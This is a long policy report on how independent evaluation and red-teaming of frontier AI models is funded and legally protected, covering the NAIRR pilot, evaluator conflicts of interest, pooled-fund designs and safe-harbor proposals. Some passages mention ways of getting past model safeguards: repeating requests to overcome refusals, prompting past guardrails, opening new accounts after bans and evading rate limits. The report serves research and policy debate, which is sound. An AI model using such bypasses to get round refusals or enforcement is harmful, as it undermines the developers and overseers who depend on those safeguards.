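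The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals invited projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to MeriTalk. In *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, the pilot asked applicants to show that they needed advanced computing and knew how to use it, and to estimate how much they would use. Projects were to finish within six months. NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35 projects. A broader call opened in May 2024 for any research that advances AI, with 12-month awards.

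The pilot had served more than 400 research teams and educators by September 2025 and about 900 a year later. In March 2025 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would formally establish NAIRR in law. The bill had not passed by September 2025, according to Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026.

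NSF went ahead without the law, and in September 2025 it invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives the award's value as $35 million over five years. Tech Brew had reported $35 million a year, which would have been five times as much.

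The award pays for a new centre that will run a national web portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply machines, data and models. NSF's call for bids ruled out spending the money on research projects or on the hardware that researchers use, and the centre may not use it to run competitions for new computing resources. Even without these restrictions, $35 million would not pay for one frontier training run.

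The computing therefore has to come from elsewhere. In the first round, it came from machines the government already funded. NCSA, the supercomputing centre in Illinois, reported that 27 of the 35 projects used NSF-funded systems and eight used systems supported by the Department of Energy. Companies have since supplied some of it. For example, Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects* describes eight projects that used software and models from Red Hat and IBM until June 2026. The centre will also coordinate with a separate NSF programme that brings together universities, governments, companies and philanthropists to expand regional computing.

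None of this guarantees NAIRR a supply of chips. ACCESS, NSF's existing programme for allocating supercomputer time, has funding only until 2027. A new portal could make it much easier to apply for computing time without increasing the amount available.

### What a NAIRR allocation buys

The winners' announcements give some idea of how large an allocation is. NYU Tandon reported 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, for a project on AI vision. The University of Utah reported 20,000 hours on the same machine for research on compressing language models. At the A100 price in *AgentHER*, these allocations are worth about $52,500 and $21,000.

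Either would be plenty to fine-tune a small model hundreds of times but far too little to train a large one, since even 50,000 hours is under 2% of what training DeepSeek-V3.2 would take on H100s.

PaperBench, a benchmark created by OpenAI, tests whether an AI agent can replicate 20 published research papers. It bears on how soon AI could automate AI research, one of the dangers that risk reports try to estimate. Hugging Face puts the cost of one full evaluation of OpenAI's o1 at about $9,500, including about $8,000 for access to the model, $1,320 for grading and roughly $360 for 240 hours of GPU time. A researcher with 50,000 GPU-hours would have enough GPU time for about 200 such evaluations, but would still need money for model access and grading to run even one on a closed model.

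Academics need token credits more than supercomputer time to test frontier models. NAIRR can supply some, because its partners contribute models as well as computers. NSF and the Department of Energy have also started arrangements that let researchers pay for model access through their grants, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025). Expanding these arrangements would probably help evaluation more than spending the same money on GPUs.

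The objection to company donations is more serious for credits. A government can give researchers time on its own supercomputers without asking a developer. But if it relies on developers to donate access to closed models, the companies under study can decide how much testing is done. Buying access at the normal price with public money avoids this, though the developer still sets the price and the terms of use.

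Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that publicly funded schemes like NAIRR need safeguards to keep research independent of the government. Her concern has some basis, since the grants that NSF began cancelling en masse in April 2025 included work on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive.

It is also unclear how much of NAIRR goes to safety or evaluation. NSF and the San Diego centre publish only totals, with no breakdown by subject. The first 35 projects answered a call about trustworthy AI, but they included Utah's work on compression, which has little to do with checking developers' claims. Even if all 35 counted, they would be about 4% of the 900 teams and educators. Later projects cover subjects including drug design, permafrost and AI safety. The pilot publishes the title and abstract of each supported project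 online, so one person could probably make a reasonable count in a week or two.

NAIRR can succeed as a science programme without filling the gap in policy research. It has no obligation to reserve computing time for evaluations that governments need, and its early timetable was too slow for urgent ones. A scheme to inform decisions like the June order against Fable 5 would have to release computing credits to pre-approved teams within days.

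### Britain, Europe and California

The largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. A team using all of them could in principle repeat DeepSeek-V3.2's training in about three weeks, but many projects share the machine. British academics and companies can apply for time, so the scheme supports the country's AI industry as well as independent research.

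Europe's AI Factories form a larger network and have a more commercial purpose. They combine publicly funded supercomputers in several countries with training and advice, and focus particularly on start-ups and small companies. AI Compute Access, a guide to such schemes, describes a network of "Antennas" that lets other countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Serbia, use the Factories without each paying for a new supercomputer. The EU committed about €55 million to the Antennas, and national governments matched that sum. A university group can apply to the Factories, but it competes with companies that want to build products.

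California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, created a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report to the legislature by January 2027, if the state provided the money. The law's stated purpose includes safe and ethical AI, which is closer to policy research than Europe's industrial aims. But researchers cannot run tests on CalCompute until it is built, and its designers have yet to show how they would divide computing time between safety work and other uses.

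The main limitation of these schemes, as with NAIRR, is that they mostly offer chips, which do not give researchers access to closed models. They would help most with research on large open-weight models, which need more than the four GPUs a typical academic has.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

Open-weight models let academics do white-box research without a developer's permission. A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas a developer can change or withdraw a closed one during a study. Many academics already work this way. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most common choice in the papers they collected.

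The best open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed by four months on average since January. Epoch found a wider gap in hacking skill, of six to seven months in October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. AISI had earlier found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's later figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests.

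A model that is only months behind the frontier can be much less capable when the frontier advances in jumps. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on AISI's simulated attack. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Someone who had studied only Kimi K3 would have had little idea whether any model could finish the attack.

How much this matters depends on the policy question. To decide whether to restrict a particular closed model, an official needs results from that model. The closed model's classifiers and monitoring are part of the product, while users can remove any equivalent from an open-weight model. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, and that repeating a request was enough to get past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals.

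A six-month-old model is usually good enough for research on methods. Researchers could, for example, plant flaws in one and compare how easily the flaws can be found with different levels of access, without examining the internals of GPT-6 Astra.

Sometimes the policy question is about the open-weight model itself. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This finding is directly useful to officials because it suggests that software makers have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Officials can also see from it what anyone can do with a model that can't be recalled.

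Low prices make some models more attractive to researchers. Running *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents on natural hazards, cost $3,272 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 85, and $44 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 74. A team could develop and debug its test on the cheaper model, then pay for one or two final runs on the expensive one.

### Whether computing power is the binding limit

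Much useful policy research needs little computing power. Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview relied on public scores, and METR found the flaws in Anthropic's survey evidence by reading it. Good design also saves money. In Hugging Face's comparison of two agents on the same web-browsing test, one cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while the other cost $171 and scored 42%.

Hugging Face nevertheless argues that money now limits academics, government institutes and journalists more than technical ability does. It proposes a shared format for test results, which it hosts. Hugging Face has an interest in this proposal, but the proposal is sensible because four organisations that want the same result shouldn't each have to pay for it. Selecting a smaller set of questions also reduces costs. Researchers cut the cost of older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more without changing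 the ranking of models much, but the best reduction so far for tests of agents is a factor of between two and 3.5.

METR's work suggests that staff time can run out before computing power does. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one model takes about 1,000 runs, which should finish in a day. In practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated, so a larger computing budget alone would not remove the delay. After its May 2026 update, METR still had no published estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it gives limited capacity as one reason for such gaps.

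An experiment could separate these explanations. A funder might ask officials to list the questions they need answered about frontier models, then randomly assign 120 qualified academic teams to four groups of 30. One group would get $25,000 in token credits, another GPU time worth the same, and a third $25,000 of a software engineer's time. The fourth would get nothing until the study ended. After six months, reviewers who did not know what each team had received would count the questions it had answered well.

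If the teams with credits answered far more questions than the rest, the limit would be money for testing closed models. If the teams with GPUs did best, the results would favour schemes like NAIRR, and if those with engineers did best, they would suggest that governments should pay for people first. If all four groups did about equally well, something else would be holding them back, such as access that developers do not sell. The teams should also keep a list of the projects they gave up and why, because surveys of published papers miss these. The grants would cost $2.25 million in total, less than a third of what the NAIRR operations centre will receive in an average year.

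## Whether it matters who pays the evaluators

Evaluators depend on funders for salaries and tokens, and funders can withdraw that support. A funder may therefore influence what evaluators find without asking for anything. Funding for testing frontier models comes from fees, grants and free credits provided by developers, and from philanthropists, governments, and funds that pool contributions from several payers.

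### Five sources of money

Fees give a developer the most direct influence, because an evaluator that depends on them has to consider whether the client will hire it again. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year from each, or 20 times CAISI's annual budget. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet.

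Free credits create a similar worry. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Long agent tests use a lot of tokens, so METR's work could become much more expensive if a developer stopped supplying them for free. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has listed free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives. A developer's general-support grant has the same weakness, because the company can decide each year whether to renew it.

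Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026 METR reported that donors had committed around $71 million in the previous six months. That is seven times CAISI's annual budget, though donors may pay it over several years. Philanthropists rarely sell AI models, but they have opinions about which dangers matter, and they can lose interest.

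Governments fund evaluators directly, through institutes such as AISI and CAISI, and indirectly. METR, for example, lists AISI among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. This could become awkward if METR had to judge a government's own work, such as the July tests in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

Pooled funds are still small. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from four developers and several philanthropists. A single developer cannot cut off an evaluator funded by a pool. But the contributors can all lose interest at once, and whoever runs the pool has a lot of power over a small profession.

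### How the issuer-pays problem works

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages paid a credit rating agency to grade it. If the grade was too low, the bank could go to another agency. Kalkar and colleagues call this the "issuer-pays" model, and they think AI evaluation is moving toward the same model.

Suppose a developer hires two firms to examine the same bypass of a safeguard. One rates it serious and the other minor, and both can defend their view because the industry has no agreed severity scale. The developer hires the more lenient firm for its next model. The stricter firm loses income and has to lay off staff or judge the next bypass more leniently, while new firms notice which approach wins work. After a few rounds, the standard has fallen without anyone lying.

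A developer that can choose which finished reports to publish can make a safeguard look more reliable than it is, even if evaluators don't change their behaviour. Suppose a safeguard fails 4% of the time, and honest evaluators' estimates follow a bell curve centred on that figure, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the developer commissions three estimates and publishes the lowest, the published figure will average about 3.2%. With ten estimates, it will average about 2.5%.

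Bond ratings are good evidence that it matters who pays. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when Moody's was already charging issuers. In a 2012 paper, the accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while it charged investors, and the difference disappeared after it started charging issuers. Its ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

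Who pays the evaluators can matter a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the 80% reflects the combined effect of all the changes, not just the change of payer.

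Fees for other services can have the same effect. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions for consulting. They argue that Andersen overlooked signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

Koivula and Tlaie, like Kalkar and colleagues, infer the effect on AI evaluators from other industries and do not measure it. The 2026 map of who funds the evaluations in system cards records the funding but not whether the findings differ with it. The comparison with bonds and factories is also imperfect. A frontier developer has few evaluators to choose from, which should weaken the effect. But there are few developers too, so one client can provide a large part of an evaluator's income, and a developer that dislikes every available evaluator can often do without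 one.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating of the risk in three reviews in 2026, although it takes no fees from developers. Apollo Research usually asks to be paid but has published unflattering results about OpenAI's o3. The two organisations studied different questions about different models, so these results are very weak evidence about the influence of money.

### What METR, Apollo Research and Accenture accept

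METR and Apollo Research have almost opposite rules. METR refuses developers' money but accepts free tokens. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, and it refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also commits it to turning down work if payment depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research, and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation.

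Apollo's approach has some merit, because a contract fixes the price before anyone knows the result, whereas a donor company can change how much it gives afterwards. But Apollo's rules don't prevent a dissatisfied client from hiring another evaluator next time, which is how the issuer-pays problem usually arises.

Apollo's finances have since become more commercial. It began as a nonprofit project and received a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy, on top of earlier support. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its research and evaluations. It had raised money from investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, to develop products that monitor AI agents, and it planned to sell them first to companies at the frontier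 of building or using such agents. Some of the companies Apollo evaluates could therefore also become customers for its software.

To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first mission director. If the board grows to six, it will have a second such seat. In either case the other directors would hold two-thirds of the seats, so mission directors could object to a bad decision but probably not block it.

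METR's donation rules have become stricter. Barnes once said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

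The ban does not cover investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it. METR also receives money from charities' pooled funds. A developer's employee could presumably give to one of these without directing the gift to METR. Such money would put little pressure on METR, but the ban is narrower than the phrase "no AI company money" suggests.

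Accenture has much broader commercial ties with Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's announcement says the two companies agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude and planned to invest jointly in a centre to design new services for Accenture's clients. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could easily afford to lose the evaluation work, although the managers of Faculty, the Accenture business that leads that work, might feel differently. The greater risk is that an alarming report about Claude would upset clients to whom Accenture had recommended it.

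FAR.AI, a research organisation that also does paid work for developers, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers, a rule that others could copy. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, and it will delay publication to prevent harm to the public but not to protect a company from competitive harm. If Apollo's reports on OpenAI stated what share of Apollo's revenue came from OpenAI, readers could judge how much Apollo would lose by offending OpenAI.

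### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its largest donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from it between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling $34.6 million and including one of $22.7 million. This makes a single funder very important to Epoch, which is one of the few groups that do this work and wrote the most thorough public check of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview.

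That funder has had close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in the same 2021 funding round as Tallinn and Schmidt. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior member of the funder's AI staff, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. The funder also gave $1,515,000 in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, though it is not on METR's current list of supporters.

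Open Philanthropy has dealt with such ties mainly by disclosing them. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it stated on the grant's web page that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. It has also published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, which covers how staff disclose and resolve conflicts and how the rules apply to investigating and recommending grants. Readers can use disclosures to decide which findings to examine more carefully, but they can't tell from a disclosure whether a finding is biased.

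Epoch's review of Mythos Preview is a small test of whether funders influence evaluators' findings. A group trying to please Anthropic's friends would have endorsed the company's whole claim, but Epoch endorsed only half. Funders worried about catastrophic risk might be expected to reward alarming results, yet METR, which has several such donors, accepted Anthropic's low ratings. Neither case suggests that funders are paying for particular conclusions.

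Funders more obviously influence which subjects evaluators study. Coefficient Giving invited proposals for new benchmarks only if they tested AI agents for abilities relevant to global catastrophes, such as hacking or automating AI research. British and American government institutes used two benchmarks it had funded in an earlier round, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A private funder therefore helped to determine what two governments measured. The programme would have been less useful to a government worried about discrimination or chatbots' effects on children.

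Coefficient Giving argues that governments need reliable measurements and did not have them. In its view, existing tests were too easy, covered only some of the risks, and were better at showing that a model was safe than that it was dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for funding the tests it chose, but also for having more funders, since someone else will have to pay for the subjects it leaves out.

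Gifts from developers' staff and founders are a harder problem, because many of these people own shares. An evaluator that received shares in Anthropic, or relied on donors who held them, would lose money if its report lowered the share price. This would be true even if the donors planned to give their shares away, since a higher price would mean more money for their causes. METR's ban avoids the problem, but it also turns away people who understand the work and want to support it. The earlier limit of half its funding would have protected it only weakly, because few organisations can lose half their income without laying people off.

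### Two designs for a pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, to which leading developers would contribute voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring companies to pay, and would divide the work among several bodies.

| | AI Assessment Fund | Kalkar and colleagues' fund |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Voluntary, perhaps 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI | Compulsory fees on a sliding scale, based on the expected work |
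| Who decides which evaluators qualify | The fund at first, accreditation bodies later | A designation and oversight body |
| Who assigns an evaluator to a company | The fund | A committee under a separately governed fund administrator |
| Protection against long-term dependence | Rotating evaluators after a set period | Rotation or competitive bidding |

Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, a developer with a new model to assess would pay its fee in advance. Qualified evaluators would submit plans, and the committee would compare prices only among plans that met its technical and security requirements. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator in stages, such as after it collected its data and after it delivered its final assessment. The evaluator would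 earn the same amount however many failures it found. The administrator would not need to see the findings, which would make it harder to punish an evaluator for them.

The money would go into five accounts: evaluations, a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, shared methods and support for newcomers, public reporting, and administration. The reserve may be the best idea in the plan, because neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test. The auditors' measurements in Gujarat were also repeated.

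Both proposals differ from financial auditing. Kalkar and colleagues take much of their design from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that supervises auditors. Listed companies must pay fees to fund the board, but they still choose and pay their own auditors, so a fund that assigned and paid evaluators would go further than accounting has.

The voluntary fund is more vulnerable to companies withdrawing. A developer that disliked two reports in a row could stop contributing, just as Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI. Paying several years in advance would help. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust intended to last six years. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. A legal duty to pay is much stronger protection, but unless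 the same law gives evaluators a right of access, a company could pay its fee and still keep them out.

Another weakness of the voluntary formula is that it is based on capital spending, which does not usually include rent for computing power. Koivula and Tlaie calculate that 0.05% of capital spending would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The formula works for companies such as Google and Meta, which build their own data centres, but Anthropic rents much of its computing power. A formula based on total computing costs would be fairer.

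Under both designs, industry or government could capture the administrator. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, but they would ask the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, to convene its founders and supply the first money. The Forum would thus have influence when the fund wrote its first rules. Kalkar and colleagues keep companies and evaluators out of the administrator's governance, and want a public body to approve its budget and an outsider to audit it every year. But they place the administrator inside the body that decides which evaluators qualify, so a government that controlled that body could influence both the administrator and the decisions about who qualifies.

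Compulsory fees alone do not prevent capture. American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their products since 1992, and the agency negotiates its review deadlines with them every five years. Supervisors can also leak confidential plans to the firms they oversee. In 2018 American prosecutors charged former staff of the accounting board and of the audit firm KPMG over confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. A fund for AI evaluation would likewise have to keep its plans for repeat tests secret.

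A shortage of qualified evaluators would hurt the two funds differently. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will take roughly 100 person-weeks. Assessing five developers twice a year at that depth would take about 1,000 person-weeks, or 22 people working full time. That is demanding but possible, since METR alone has about 35 employees. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to examine products, such as a school tutoring program built on a frontier model, which is a much larger task. It would require far more people, with knowledge of many fields, and their fund's account for training and newcomers would take years to produce them.

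The AI Assessment Fund would initially require evaluators to have a track record in red teaming, which would exclude amateurs but also new competitors. If only three or four organisations qualified, rotating among them would make little difference, and one conflict of interest could leave a developer with little choice of evaluator. METR would also have to decide whether a voluntary contribution from Anthropic still counted as AI company money after passing through a fund. It could more easily accept the proceeds of a compulsory fee, which resembles the government money it already takes.

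### Comparing findings on the same model

A cheap first study could use existing reports. Researchers would collect findings by differently funded evaluators about the same models, remove the names, and ask experts to rate how severe each problem was and how severe the report made it sound. They could also compare Apollo's reports from before and after it took investors' money in January 2026, using METR's reports over the same period as a control. This before-and-after comparison would resemble the study of Standard & Poor's, but it would have far fewer cases, and the models would be changing quickly over the period.

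An experiment would give a much clearer answer. Researchers would plant four flaws in each of several models and randomly assign evaluation teams to three groups. In the first, a developer would pay the team and decide whether to rehire it. In the second, a pooled fund would pay, but the developer would still decide whether to rehire the team. In the third, the fund would both pay the team and assign its work. The developers' rehiring decisions would have to be real, because a team that doesn't risk losing future work has no reason to be lenient.

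If teams reported 80% of the planted flaws under one arrangement and 60% under another, a study with 80 flaws per group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four flaws per assessment, that means 20 assessments in each group, and somewhat more in practice because one team's results on its four flaws are not independent. If each assessment takes four person-weeks and evaluators cost $250,000 a year, the 60 assessments would cost about $1.3 million in staff.

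Either pooled fund would probably solve most of the problem if the only teams that were lenient about the flaws were those that developers paid. But if the teams that needed an invitation were just as lenient, changing who pays would achieve little until the law gave evaluators a right to return.

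## Whether contracts and law deter research, and whether safe harbors help

Unlike evaluators with a contract, most people who look for flaws in a public model don't have permission to test it, and if they try to get past its safeguards they usually break the developer's terms of service. The developer can then close their accounts. In the United States, it could also sue them for breach of contract or under one of two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is aimed at hackers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids people to get around the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

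### Reprisals and the fear of them

Losing an account is the most likely reprisal. In their 2024 paper proposing a safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues reported knowing of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot judge how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had good reasons.

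The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who investigated with Gary Marcus whether Midjourney's image generator was copying other people's work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspended users got no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten that it would "come find" users whose knowing copyright infringement cost it money, and collect that money from them. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is partly a participant's account, but he and Marcus had already published their findings under their own names.

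Lawsuits are much rarer. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor later campaigners for safe harbors report that a developer has sued anyone for testing a model's safeguards in good faith. The closest case they found was OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by The New York Times. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the newspaper's experiments with ChatGPT amounted to hacking, but it was defending itself against a wealthy opponent.

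Social media companies have gone further. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised it, and a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024. Defending such a case can take a nonprofit a lot of time and money even if it wins. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared it would sue them.

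A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) against someone who only types prompts into their own account would probably be weak. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. In 2020, a federal judge had ruled that academics who planned to test job sites for discrimination using fake profiles would not commit a crime under the act just by breaching the sites' terms. But the Supreme Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, and a company can still sue for breach of contract.

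The legal risk rises after a company bans a researcher. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had broken the CFAA by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. A researcher who opens a second account after losing the first is in a similar position, though no court seems to have decided such a case about an AI model.

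Section 1201 is the least likely basis for a claim against someone who only prompts a model, because the Copyright Office said in 2024 that common ways of testing models do not violate it.

Researchers' fear is only slightly better documented than lawsuits. Longpre et al. collected observations from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting. Some shared findings only with close contacts, or chose milder subjects, such as text attacks instead of disturbing images or models that use tools. Longpre et al. acknowledge that they heard only from people who had decided to do safety research. Their sample therefore excluded anyone the terms of service had scared off completely, and could understate the deterrent effect. However, they also list dozens of published attacks on well-known models, and they found that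 OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. The terms did not stop this research, though they may have narrowed and delayed it.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked how each company enforced its rules and whether it offered researchers special access, rewarded reports of flaws and promised not to sue. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. They found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

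Several of the companies had already promised not to sue good-faith security researchers, but these promises covered traditional problems such as breaking into someone else's account, not getting a chatbot to write hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. According to the organisers' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, Cohere and OpenAI were partial exceptions. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal.

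The proposal asks each developer to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, the company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any conflicting terms of service. Under the technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer an appeal if it did, and reinstate researchers it had suspended by mistake. It could not restrict research for conflicting with its commercial interests.

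In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covered. They would report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days afterward. They would not disrupt the service, harm its users or deliberately look at other people's data. If they came across private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

A doctoral student might suspect that a chatbot gives advice on self-harm more readily in Zulu than in English, and plan to send 3,000 prompts because the failure may be rare. If an automated system suspends the account after 1,100 prompts, the chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts on average falls from 95% to about 67%. The student also loses access for every other project that uses the account.

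Without a safe harbor, the student can write to customer support and wait for a reply. The 2024 proposal offers two ways to avoid or reverse the suspension. One is for the student's university to review the plan beforehand and issue an access key. The company can trace all use of the key to the university, which is responsible for any misuse. The other is for the student to appeal after the suspension. The company then has to decide by published criteria within a set time and give its reasons, though Longpre and colleagues would prefer someone outside the company to review appeals. If the appeal succeeds, the student finishes the test, reports the flaw, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes.

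The university route has a drawback that the paper mentions only briefly. A university that is liable for misuse may refuse the studies that most need protection, because its lawyers will dislike them. Students at small institutions and people outside universities might find no one willing to vouch for them. The paper suggests that NAIRR could help choose the partner organisations and include nonprofits among them.

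Neither route protects the student from criminal law. Asking a model to produce sexual images of children, for instance, can be a crime even for someone testing whether it will refuse. No company can waive that, so governments would have to make the exception. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests.

### The copyright ruling and its successor

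Another group of researchers sought federal protection through the Copyright Office, which recommends temporary exemptions from section 1201 every three years. In the cycle that ended in October 2024, the office considered a petition for an exemption covering research on the trustworthiness of AI systems. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote letters calling for such protection.

The Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for AI security research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office believed an exemption would not cure the harms researchers had described, and said other agencies or Congress might want to act instead. Most of those harms came from developers' control over accounts, and a copyright exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

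The Office's reasons for refusing the exemption helped researchers more than granting it might have. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office stated that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201: using prompts to get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. The Center welcomed this clarification, partly because its own Hacking Policy Council had asked for it. Courts don't have to follow the Office's interpretation, but a company that threatened a researcher over a jailbreak would have to explain why the Office was wrong.

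The centre warns that breaking encryption or digital locks for a purpose other than security, such as measuring discrimination, probably still violates section 1201. The ruling also does not affect the CFAA. So a suspended student who opens a new account would be fairly safe from a copyright claim but would face a stronger hacking claim than before the suspension.

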